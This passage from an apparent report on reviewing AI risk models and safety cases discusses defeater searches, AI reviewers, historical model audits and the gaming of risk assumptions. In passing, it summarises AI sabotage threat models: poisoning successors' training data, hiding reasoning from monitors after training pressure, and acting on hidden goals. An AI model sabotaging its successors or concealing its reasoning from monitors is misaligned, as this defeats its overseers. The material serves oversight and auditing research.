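Assurance 2.0, a method for safety cases developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires a systematic search for defeaters. The developer first builds a positive case from evidence and explicit steps of reasoning. Challengers then build a negative case. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it casts doubt on counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim. Any remaining doubts go on a list, and someone has to decide whether they are small enough to accept.

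Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the method to part of a hypothetical safety case for cyber misuse. One claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. To make the argument valid, they had to state the assumption that each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. The evidence for the shutdown was a successful test of the emergency procedure, and they recorded as a defeater that the company might not follow the procedure under real pressure.

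Two suggested ways to find defeaters are a checklist and a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and look for the most likely reason. One checklist item is whether a term such as "uplift" means the same thing throughout the argument. The team that wrote the case searches first, followed by colleagues who didn't work on it, and then outsiders.

The study treats outside red-teamers, whose job is to attack the argument, as essential to a credible search. Because they want to find flaws, they can offset the developer's confirmation bias, much as a prosecutor offsets a defence lawyer's bias. The direct evidence is limited and consists mainly of practitioners' reports. One describes an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

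Reviewers may find more defeaters than they have time to investigate. The study recommends starting with those that are likely to hold, would do the most damage to the argument and take little effort to check. An executable model makes the damage easier to measure, because the reviewer can often enter the objection and read off the new uplift.

The surviving doubts are hard to combine into a single figure, such as 95% confidence that the uplift is below $100 million. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on the seven-day claim, which depended on seven probabilities. If all seven parts have to hold and are independent, each needs a probability of about 99.3% to give 95% overall. With lower, illustrative probabilities, multiplying them gave 20%, and a more cautious method that adds up the doubts gave zero. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because each additional uncertain claim lowers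 the total.

The study also got numbers by asking a panel of 50 simulated experts, all running on the small language model GPT-4o-mini, how likely eight defeaters were to hold. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise, which shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that it is accurate. The study cites an earlier set of 19 interviews with practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and only one a positive view.

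The study reports that trying to produce the figures still improved the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the figures only for comparisons, such as between two versions of an argument. A regulator would learn more from a list of unresolved defeaters and each one's effect on the uplift than from a statement that the reviewer is 87% confident.

### Building a rival model and returning the edits

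Reviewers who only edit the developer's file may never question the parts they leave unchanged. They can guard against this by building a small rival model from different evidence. Suppose the reviewer starts from the victims instead of the attackers. There are 20,000 companies at risk, and the reviewer estimates from insurance claims that 1 in 500 suffers a successful ransomware attack each year, or 40 attacks. Underwriters expect the AI system to raise the rate to 1 in 200, or 100 attacks. At $2 million each, the 60 additional attacks give an uplift of $120 million a year.

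The rival model supports the figure of 40 attacks without AI, which is evidence against the unscaled version of the weak-and-strong model. With AI, the rival model gives 100 attacks and the developer's gives 87, so the two sides can look for the reason for the difference. Perhaps the underwriters expected more criminals to join in than the developer did.

Jackson and colleagues note that weather forecasters average several models and give more weight to those that have predicted better. Models of catastrophic AI risk have no track record of predictions, so any weights would be guesswork. The reviewer should report both $94 million and $120 million, because an average would hide that one is a pass and the other a failure.

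Finally, the reviewer returns the file as a new version, with a separate switch for each edit. The regulator can then see every combination:

| Treatment of companies | Chance of getting in: 0.25 | Chance of getting in: 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| All alike (developer's version) | $94.2 million | $129.1 million |
| Weak and strong, scaled to 40 attacks without AI | $98.6 million | $134.3 million |
| Weak and strong, unscaled | $182.3 million | $248.4 million |

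The switches matter because each edit's effect depends on the other edits. Raising the chance of getting in to 0.30 adds about $35 million in the top row and $66 million in the bottom row.

The table also suggests investigating the chance of getting in next. If it is 0.30, the system fails in every row, and nobody needs to settle the argument about weak and strong companies. A trial of about 600 attempts would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.25 and 0.30, whereas measuring the chance of getting in to within a percentage point would take about 10,000. If the trial supports 0.25, the argument about weak and strong companies becomes important again.

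Each review should name the version it covers. For example, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could do much of this work. They can rerun a file thousands of times, compare its formulas with the documentation, and propose defeaters faster than people can. But the published tests mostly concern written arguments, and some used AI systems that are now well behind the best.

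In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review four assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases). All four models found inconsistencies and ambiguous claims, but they also made things up and overlooked some unsupported claims. In a safety case for a medical infusion pump, two different claims had the same label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that neither had any evidence. Step-by-step instructions and a worked example improved the reviews. The models did worst at judging whether a case contained enough information, partly because they hadn't received the documents it referred to. A complete package might therefore help an AI reviewer as much as a human one.

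Judging the quality of an objection is harder than producing one, even for people. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) used 171 AI-generated objections, called defeaters, for a car's cruise control and a protection system at the CERN particle physics laboratory. Two experts had scored how well each defeater described the flaw, its location and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

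The researchers then trained an automated grader on the defeaters that the two experts had scored the same way. Its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, averaged 0.84 out of 1. But training on cases where the experts agree doesn't show which expert is right when they disagree. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) also found that AI tools for identifying defeaters had limited coverage and still relied on human judgement.

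Newer AI systems have struggled with a related task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI systems can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, as judged by experienced researchers. The best system, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each system's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, and most of the scores were hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best systems on general tests of AI agents.

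Choosing between research proposals and reviewing a risk model are different tasks, but both require judgements that nobody can check against a known answer. People also find these judgements hard. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study had an estimated agreement of only 53% before they discussed their disagreements. After discussion, it was 68% for the preferences they felt strongly about. The 77% figure comes from pairs with a clear gap in scores. Two human reviewers of a risk model might benefit from the same procedure, which resembles the IDEA protocol.

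An executable model makes an AI reviewer more useful because it reduces the number of objections people have to judge. If an AI system proposes 200 changes to the inputs, a computer can run them all and sort them by their effect on the uplift. People can then study the changes that would move the uplift past $100 million. They still have to decide whether an input such as 180 criminal groups is plausible. Objections to the model's structure also take more work to test than changes to its inputs.

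Developers will use AI as well, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent even when no person understands the argument. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. Before anyone reruns the file, a reviewer could ask the developer's lead modeller to predict how the uplift would change if the chance of getting in were 0.30. The researchers have devised tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

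They also identify attacks on the safety review itself as a possible route to harm. An AI reviewer should therefore work on a copy of the file and shouldn't be the AI system under assessment.

### Who pays the reviewer, and who chooses

A developer may not rehire a reviewer who raises its risk estimate from $94.2 million, which passes, to $129.1 million, which fails. Paying reviewers from public funds solves only part of this problem, because a developer that chooses its reviewer from a list can still pick the most lenient one.

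Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as an idea that needs research, and some participants in their workshop wanted an independent pool of organisations to draw on. A regulator could charge developers a fee, keep a list of qualified reviewers for each type of risk and pick one at random. This works less well when only three or four organisations are qualified, because each knows it will soon review the same developer again.

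Paying outsiders for each defeater they find, as software companies do for security flaws, would attract more reviewers. But a flat rate would reward trivial objections, and a rate based on the change in estimated uplift would reward exaggerated ones, so a neutral third party would have to uphold each objection before the reviewer was paid.

Good reviewing can create a conflict of interest. If the developer adopts the reviewer's division into weak and strong companies, the same reviewer would be checking their own work the following year and would have a reason to defend it. Jackson and colleagues would therefore separate advice from audit, and they cite independent verification and validation as an established way to do so. A different reviewer could take over for the next version, using the version history to see who proposed each change. The new reviewer would need time to learn the model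 but would be more likely to question assumptions that everyone else had come to accept.

Even a reviewer chosen by lot and paid by the regulator depends on the developer for the file and the records. METR could read the unredacted sabotage report because Anthropic chose to share it. A regulator that wants the same access for every review needs a legal right to demand the full package.

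## What reviews of explicit models have found

A legal right to the full package is useful only if reviewers who get it find errors that matter. Outsiders have examined explicit models in nuclear power, medicine and AI forecasting, and found serious problems in all three fields. This supports the claim that explicit models are easier to audit than prose, though reviewers find serious problems in prose too.

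### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. Earlier attempts to estimate the chance of a nuclear accident had produced wildly inconsistent results, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study took three years and cost $3 million, according to an NRC history. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT analysed two reactors with fault trees and event trees, then extended the results to 100 reactors. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at 1 in 5 billion per year.

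When the NRC announced the study, it claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to cause fatal accidents. Critics attacked the calculations. After a complaint from Congress, the NRC appointed seven specialists, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review the calculations. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which reported in September 1978.

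Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted the study's method, arguing that a fault tree only applies logic and so can't be wrong in principle. They also valued the study for showing which accidents mattered most. It had traced the largest share of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a check valve problem that the affected plants had already dealt with.

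They were much harder on the numbers. Their most striking example concerns the control rods that shut a reactor down. The study needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, given that a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. It started from two extreme assumptions:

- The rods fail independently. All three then fail about once in a trillion attempts.
- One rod failure in every hundred takes the other rods with it. All three then fail about once in a million attempts.

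The study multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gives 1 in a billion. An ordinary average gives 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Nothing in the evidence favoured one kind of average over the other, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

A second example comes from the study's analysis of a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. The last four pressure relief valves failed after five and a half hours, and the study calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. It had assumed that failures arrive at random and had set the average waiting time equal to the one time observed. These assumptions give 63% whatever the observed time. The valves had in fact failed because the compressed air that powered them ran out. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles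 on one tank of fuel would have a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

Some flaws made little difference. The study fitted nearly all its data to log-normal curves, even where the data looked nothing like them, but the reviewers doubted that this put any estimate off by more than a factor of two or three. Other flaws could have had large effects, such as the pattern the study assumed for radiation-induced cancers. If those cancers follow a different pattern, its estimates of cancer deaths would be 1.5 to 4 times too low.

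Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the study's estimate of the overall risk was too high or too low, because it left out some causes of failure but also gave operators too little credit for improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done to save the reactor. They were sure only that the margins of error were much too narrow. Lewis repeated this distinction on television in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

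EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, also reviewed the study and agreed with most of the criticisms, but it did take a position on whether the study overstated or understated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had probably overstated it, and that any understatement was by less than a factor of four. Access to the same calculations did not settle this question, which was the one that mattered most to the public.

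The study was also hard to audit, even though it was explicit. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and reviewers who tried to follow a calculation had to go from the main report to one appendix after another. Checking was quick where the inputs were easy to find. For example, the study claimed that strontium leaking through groundwater into a small river would stay "well below" the permitted concentration. Lewis and colleagues used the study's own figures of more than 100 curies a day and a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second, and calculated a concentration ten times the limit.

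The team did not always fix the errors that reviewers found. One company that reviewed the draft counted 45 deficiencies and judged that 34 remained in the final version. Several reviewers had asked the team to label its charts "early fatalities" because the charts left out later deaths from cancer, but the team did not. Lewis and colleagues described some NRC staff as having a "siege mentality" and thought these staff should have stopped defending the control-rod calculation long before.

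### Three Mile Island and after

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study. But it also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the method to compare accident sequences, but could use it to estimate the absolute probability of a failure only if they had adequate data.

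That restriction is awkward for AI governance because a regulator enforcing a risk threshold needs an absolute figure, and the study's absolute figures did worst under review.

Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and made it worse. The study had concluded that small leaks were a more likely route to an accident than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators, and that human error contributed heavily to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation still didn't reflect those findings.

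The accident therefore supported the study's ranking of dangers, but it was also some evidence that the study's estimate of the total risk was too low. American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years by then. If the figure was 500, and the chance of a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there was only a 2.5% chance of seeing one by that date. With a risk ten times higher, the chance would have been about 22%. One partial meltdown can't settle whether the estimate was too low, especially as the estimate was for a complete meltdown.

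The NRC learned from the episode, and in 1989 it set up a special committee to review the methods and conclusions of the successor study it was preparing on five plants. In the 1990s every American nuclear plant submitted its own risk assessment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that such assessments can also show how much a real fault, such as a broken emergency pump, matters.

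Critics held that these later assessments rested on unrealistic assumptions. Reviewers can easily overlook the assumption that the plant matches its design. At Browns Ferry, builders had broken the rules for keeping the cables of backup systems apart, so one fire disabled several systems that a fault tree would have treated as independent. Someone who reads only the model cannot discover such a violation. A reviewer of an AI risk model has the same problem if the file lists a monitoring system as covering all traffic and nobody checks the system itself.

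### Company models in medicine

Drug evaluation offers many more cases than nuclear power, because companies submit a new economic model for almost every drug they want a public health system to buy. In *Problems with the interpretation of pharmacoeconomic analyses*, Hill, Mitchell and Henry (2000) examined major submissions from drug companies to Australia's health department. They found that significant problems were common, often in the evidence about how well a drug worked and not only in the modelling. An evaluator who reran the company's model without going back to the clinical trials would have missed the problems in that evidence.

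In England, independent academic teams called external assessment groups check each company's model for NICE and can rework it with different assumptions. Since the ruling in *Eisai v NICE*, companies have been able to do the same with models built for NICE.

A count of problems doesn't show how much they matter. Take an invented drug that costs £9,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds 0.45 quality-adjusted life years, or £20,000 for each year gained. A reviewer finds two errors:

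| Correction | Extra cost | Years gained | Cost per year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £9,000 | 0.45 | £20,000 |
| The company left out a £200 blood test | £9,200 | 0.45 | about £20,400 |
| The benefit fades after two years | £9,000 | 0.27 | about £33,300 |

A study that counted errors would treat these two corrections equally. Leaving out the blood test was a clear mistake that the company would probably admit, but correcting it hardly changes the result. The second correction raises the result above £30,000, above which NICE rarely recommended a drug at the time of *Eisai*. It is also a judgement about the future, which the company can reasonably dispute.

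Thorough checking also takes more work over time. NPS MedicineWise's *Economic analysis* describes a feedback loop in Australia between companies developing more elaborate analyses and evaluators developing more sophisticated ways to check them. Drug evaluators can handle some of this extra work because they see similar models repeatedly. An AI regulator would reach its limit much sooner, which is a reason to keep early AI risk models small.

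### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. To support the scenario, the group forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and at one-thirtieth of the cost, and released the code behind the forecast.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the code for AI 2027's timeline model, which was only about 300 lines long, in spare time and without special access. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) found problems in the model's structure, its fit to past data and the way the AI 2027 group had described it.

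The simpler of the group's two models starts from METR's measurements of AI systems' "time horizon". An 80% time horizon of one hour means a system succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model's starting horizon was 15 minutes. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic expected superhuman coding at a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Eli Lifland expected it at 10 years. Each gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

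In words, this sounds like a modest acceleration. But the doubling times form a series that has a finite sum:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

In the model, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Getting from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work takes about ten doublings, or 29 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would take about 46 doublings, but still less than 45 months. A starting point 60 billion times lower therefore delays the superhuman coder by only about 15 months. A Reddit user tried the same change in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

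This is the best example in these reviews of what executable code adds. Many people read the written forecast before publication, but the problem is easiest to see when someone enters an absurd input and gets a normal-looking answer. The group had also entered the 10% as a fixed number with no uncertainty, although the result depends heavily on it.

titotal found other faults by comparing the model with facts outside it. Running it backwards implied that AI research in 2025 was moving 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was between 3% and 30%. The second model's documentation described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. And a graph that members of the group shared as the forecast's prediction didn't come from the model at all. Lifland checked it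 against real runs of the simulation and agreed that it was unrepresentative.

Better code would not have solved the deepest problem, which was that METR's data had only 11 points. titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about the data, while endorsing none of them:

| Assumption about progress | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
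| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the pace of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that soon levels off | never | never |

The group responded well. It paid titotal a $500 bounty, admitted several mistakes and agreed to correct most of them. Lifland promised to remove one argument for acceleration that, if valid, was evidence against it. Shortly before the critique appeared, he had posted an updated model that already allowed for uncertainty in the 10%. Its two versions gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, with a 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. The group maintained that 2027 was a serious possibility and that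 its forecast was still the best available. It first said that the critique would not change its median much, then conceded that it might.

titotal made mistakes too, including accusing the group of concealing that the forecasters set those dates by hand. titotal later found the dates in a table and apologised. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also objects that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

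Open code didn't guarantee that reviewers would find the faults. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another forecaster describes running the same simulation earlier and setting the probability of the accelerating curve to nearly zero because it looked suspicious, but not noticing how strange the curve was and missing many of the other problems. A model may therefore still have serious faults when a regulator sends it to one reviewer who reports none.

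By November 2026 the group had moved its forecasts earlier again. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every forecaster thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company.

The 2025 model was still poor evidence for any date, including a correct one, because its curve gave nearly the same answer for an AI system 60 billion times weaker. But the critique did not show that 2027 was wrong, because it left the other evidence about the date unchanged. If 2027 turns out to be right, the better-built model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, will have been further from the truth than the story it was meant to improve on. Regulators should expect the same from risk models. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw has shown that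 the developer's estimate is unsupported, but still has to work out whether the real risk is higher or lower.

### A review of a prose report

METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a reviewer can assess without a calculation. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues considered nine ways in which sabotage by an AI system could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors, and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. They supported this conclusion with three general claims: that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

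METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's conclusion but disputes parts of its reasoning. METR received an unredacted draft of the report in August 2025, along with an internal review and other unpublished material. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report, METR listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

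The most useful discovery came from METR asking whether training had put pressure on the AI system's written reasoning. A system penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. A spreadsheet would not have revealed this, because the developer would have entered "negligible" as an assumption and the file would still have run.

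METR could not verify the estimates Anthropic gave it of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It also could not publish Anthropic's answers. These were all limits on access, and they would have applied equally to the inputs of an explicit model.

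The prose form made it hard to tell how much a disagreement affected the conclusion. METR thought that Opus 4 might act on bad goals "instinctively", without reasoning about them in writing, and that this weakened the second and third claims. It reported only that the disagreement "slightly reduced" its confidence in the conclusion. METR also complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence mattered most, and recommended spelling out which findings would change the conclusion if they proved wrong.

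In an explicit model, a sensitivity analysis would answer that question. But the developer would first have to estimate the probability that Opus 4 had hidden goals and the probability that it could act on them unnoticed, and nobody has good evidence for either. Reviewers could then see in the file exactly how the conclusion depended on these two guesses. That would still be more information than METR had, as long as nobody treated the guesses as measurements.

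METR has continued to review prose arguments from Anthropic. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It then reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating AI research (METR, 2026).

### What a direct trial could measure

None of these reviews compared a prose argument with an explicit model of the same risk. The nuclear reviewers had a year, titotal worked in spare evenings, and METR had access to confidential documents, which the other two reviews didn't need. Differences in their findings could come from the time, the access, the reviewers' skill or the quality of the original work.

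The number of errors found is also a poor measure of how easy a document is to audit. Reviewers may find more errors in a model because they are easier to see, or because building a model creates more opportunities to make them. For example, a paragraph saying "progress will probably accelerate" could not have contained an error like the strange curve in AI 2027.

A trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would write up one risk assessment both as prose and as an explicit model, plant the same errors in each, and randomly assign reviewers to one version, with equal time and access to the evidence. Suppose there are ten planted errors, and reviewers find 50% of them in the prose and 65% in the model. If each error were an independent test, about 17 reviewers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would actually need more, because some reviewers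 are better at finding errors than others, so each reviewer's results would not be independent. SaferAI's test, in which one expert examined three falsified probabilities, was a small step in this direction, but it had no prose version and the expert knew to expect false values.

The planted errors should include a missing path to harm as well as wrong numbers. Reviewers given a working model may concentrate on its inputs, while those given only prose have no inputs to adjust and may think about the problem more broadly. If so, explicit models would help reviewers catch small errors but make them more likely to miss the most dangerous ones. The trial should also record false alarms and each reviewer's final decision, since a reviewer can find more errors and still approve the wrong system.

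## How assumptions are gamed, and what limits it

The errors that reviewers found in the Reactor Safety Study and the AI 2027 forecast look like honest mistakes. But a developer can also get a low risk estimate by choosing a slightly favourable value for every input, and a reviewer who checks the inputs one by one may find nothing wrong.

In the invented ransomware example, the AI system changes five inputs, while the damage per attack stays at $2 million. Suppose the developer lowers each of its honest estimates by 10%:

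| Input with AI | Honest estimate | Lowered by 10% | Reviewer's plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 120 | 108 | 100 to 180 |
| Attempts per group | 12 | 10.8 | 10 to 14 |
| Getting into the network | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.21 to 0.34 |
| Gaining administrator rights | 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Encrypting the files | 0.44 | 0.396 | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| **Uplift** | **$94.2 million** | **$22.9 million** | |

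The five cuts together reduce the harm with AI by 41%, from $174.2 million to $102.9 million. The harm without AI is still $80 million, so the uplift falls by 76%, from $94.2 million to $22.9 million. The original uplift was just under the $100 million threshold, so the regulator had good reason to ask for a larger safety margin. It probably wouldn't ask for one if the uplift were $22.9 million.

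Three of the lowered values are within the reviewer's plausible range, and the other two are outside it by half a percentage point or less. A sensitivity analysis that moves one input at a time gives false reassurance here, because no input's range in the shaded file includes values at which the system fails, whereas every input's range did in the honest file. Even with 180 criminal groups, the uplift is only $91.5 million because the other four inputs are still too low. If the reviewer successfully disputes one of the five values, the uplift rises only to $34.3 million.

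The reviewer can find the weakness by changing all the inputs together, since raising each by about 11% restores the original $94.2 million. The direction of the errors is also evidence. If honest estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, all five will favour the developer only once in 32 cases. That is weak evidence against one developer, but 16 or more favourable choices out of 20 would happen by chance only about six times in 1,000. These odds assume independent errors, and experts who all read the same outdated briefing could honestly err in the same direction. The reviewer also needs separate estimates of the inputs to tell whether each is too high or too low.

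A developer could also skew the baseline. If it raised each of the five inputs for the case without AI by 5% as well, the estimated uplift would fall below $1 million. This would be easier to catch, because the model would then imply about 51 successful attacks a year without AI, while police and insurers' records might show 40.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

Banking provides the best evidence on whether companies game the assumptions in their risk models. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses. Riskier loans require more capital, and banks generally want to hold less of it. Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate how risky its loans were. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

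Supervisors approved each model first, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose this approach. They moved their loans to it in stages, so for several years only some of their estimates affected their capital requirements.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this delay to test the banks' honesty. If two banks lend to the same manufacturer, their estimates of the chance that it will default within a year should be similar, even if only one bank has moved its loan to the new approach. But for the same firm in the same year, estimates that determined a bank's required capital were 22–29% lower than those that did not. Correcting that gap would raise the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%.

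The banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than they reported, because they charged higher interest on them. The largest errors were in the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk, where banks put the average chance of default at 0.06% but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that with actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of their loans under the new approach. Germany's recession in those years could have made honest forecasts too low, but the same banks' estimates for loans outside the new approach did not show the same bias.

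When banks moved existing loans to the new approach, their estimates for those loans did not fall significantly. The underestimates were worse for loans made after the reform. Banks could not change an approved model without permission, but some of its inputs required judgement, such as the quality of a firm's management. A bank could lower the result by leaving out bad news, though the study contains no accusation of fraud.

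Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied large loans that several banks had made jointly, and compared each bank's risk estimate with the median for the same loan. The 15 banks' estimates differed systematically, and banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The pattern persisted after they adjusted for lasting differences between banks, so it probably doesn't just reflect some banks being bolder than others. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders have less information.

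Estimates of the chance of default differed by up to one percentage point between banks with little capital and banks with plenty. For a typical loan, that difference could change risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total used to set a bank's capital requirement, by up to 33%. Undated slides with the same title, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, put the maximum at 20%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), keeps the main finding.

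Trading risk is easier to check, because banks learn every day whether they have lost money. A bank's value at risk is the daily loss it expects to exceed only rarely, usually on one trading day in 100. Losses should therefore exceed an accurate figure about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. Losses exceeded value at risk an average of 0.54 times a quarter, close to the expected 0.63, but the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

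A worldwide crash could explain much of that jump, so Begley and colleagues adjusted for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk 1.17 more times in the next quarter, more than double the usual rate. The banks' estimates were therefore least reliable when their capital was low, which is when regulators most needed them. Honest reporting shouldn't produce this pattern, because a riskier bank should report a higher value at risk.

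### The London Whale

A company can also lower its estimate by changing the method. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) found that reported trading risk varied systematically with the type of simulation and the amount of historical data a bank used, and that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods.

The best-known change of method took place at JPMorgan in 2012, in the London Whale case. A unit in London had built up a huge position in credit derivatives, which pay out when borrowers default. In January its value at risk exceeded its limit. The bank raised the limit temporarily, then adopted a new model that cut the reported risk by about half. The traders kept adding to the position, and the bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

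JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates when it should have used their average. The sum is twice the average, so this halved the result and made the market look calmer than it was. The bank went back to the old model in May.

The bank had started work on the new model before the unit exceeded its limit, so the episode does not prove that anyone designed the model to get around it. But the people who wanted to keep the position had a strong incentive to accept the lower figure without questioning it. People inside the bank knew that reported risk had fallen, and a full version history would only have recorded the change. A stronger safeguard would have been to keep using the old figure until someone outside the unit had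 explained the difference. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to any new version of a risk model that changes a result from fail to pass.

### Who paid for the model

Drug companies also benefit from favourable models, because health services and insurers use cost-effectiveness to decide what to buy. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) compared 8,192 analyses published since 1976, about 30% of them industry-funded. Among treatments that worked better than the alternative but cost more, the cost per quality-adjusted life year (the measure NICE uses) was 33% lower in industry-funded studies, after adjustment for the disease and the study's design.

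Some of that gap may be legitimate, since companies may pay for studies of the products they expect to do well. Xie and Zhou could not check whether each study compared the treatment with a suitable alternative. Their data also exclude unpublished unfavourable studies, so the true gap could be larger.

Xie and Zhou found a significant gap among studies based on economic models, which combine inputs from many sources and project them years ahead, but not among studies that took costs and benefits directly from a clinical trial. They attribute this difference to sponsors choosing favourable inputs, which is harder when the data come from a single trial with a registered plan. The gap was also significant among studies that scored above 3 out of 7 for quality, so good technique did not prevent it.

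### Gaming an AI risk model

An AI developer can make some choices that a bank or drug company can't, starting with which tests to run. In a method like SaferAI's, the inputs depend on benchmark scores. Suppose five benchmarks are equally suitable, and each is right on average, with a typical error of 20%. A developer that runs all five and reports only the lowest result will understate the input by about 23% on average. The developer could run every test honestly, and a reviewer who repeats the reported one may get the same score.

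The developer can also test the system half-heartedly. It could report how often the system succeeds on a single try, even though real attackers can try many times, or it could test the system without the software tools that attackers would connect to it.

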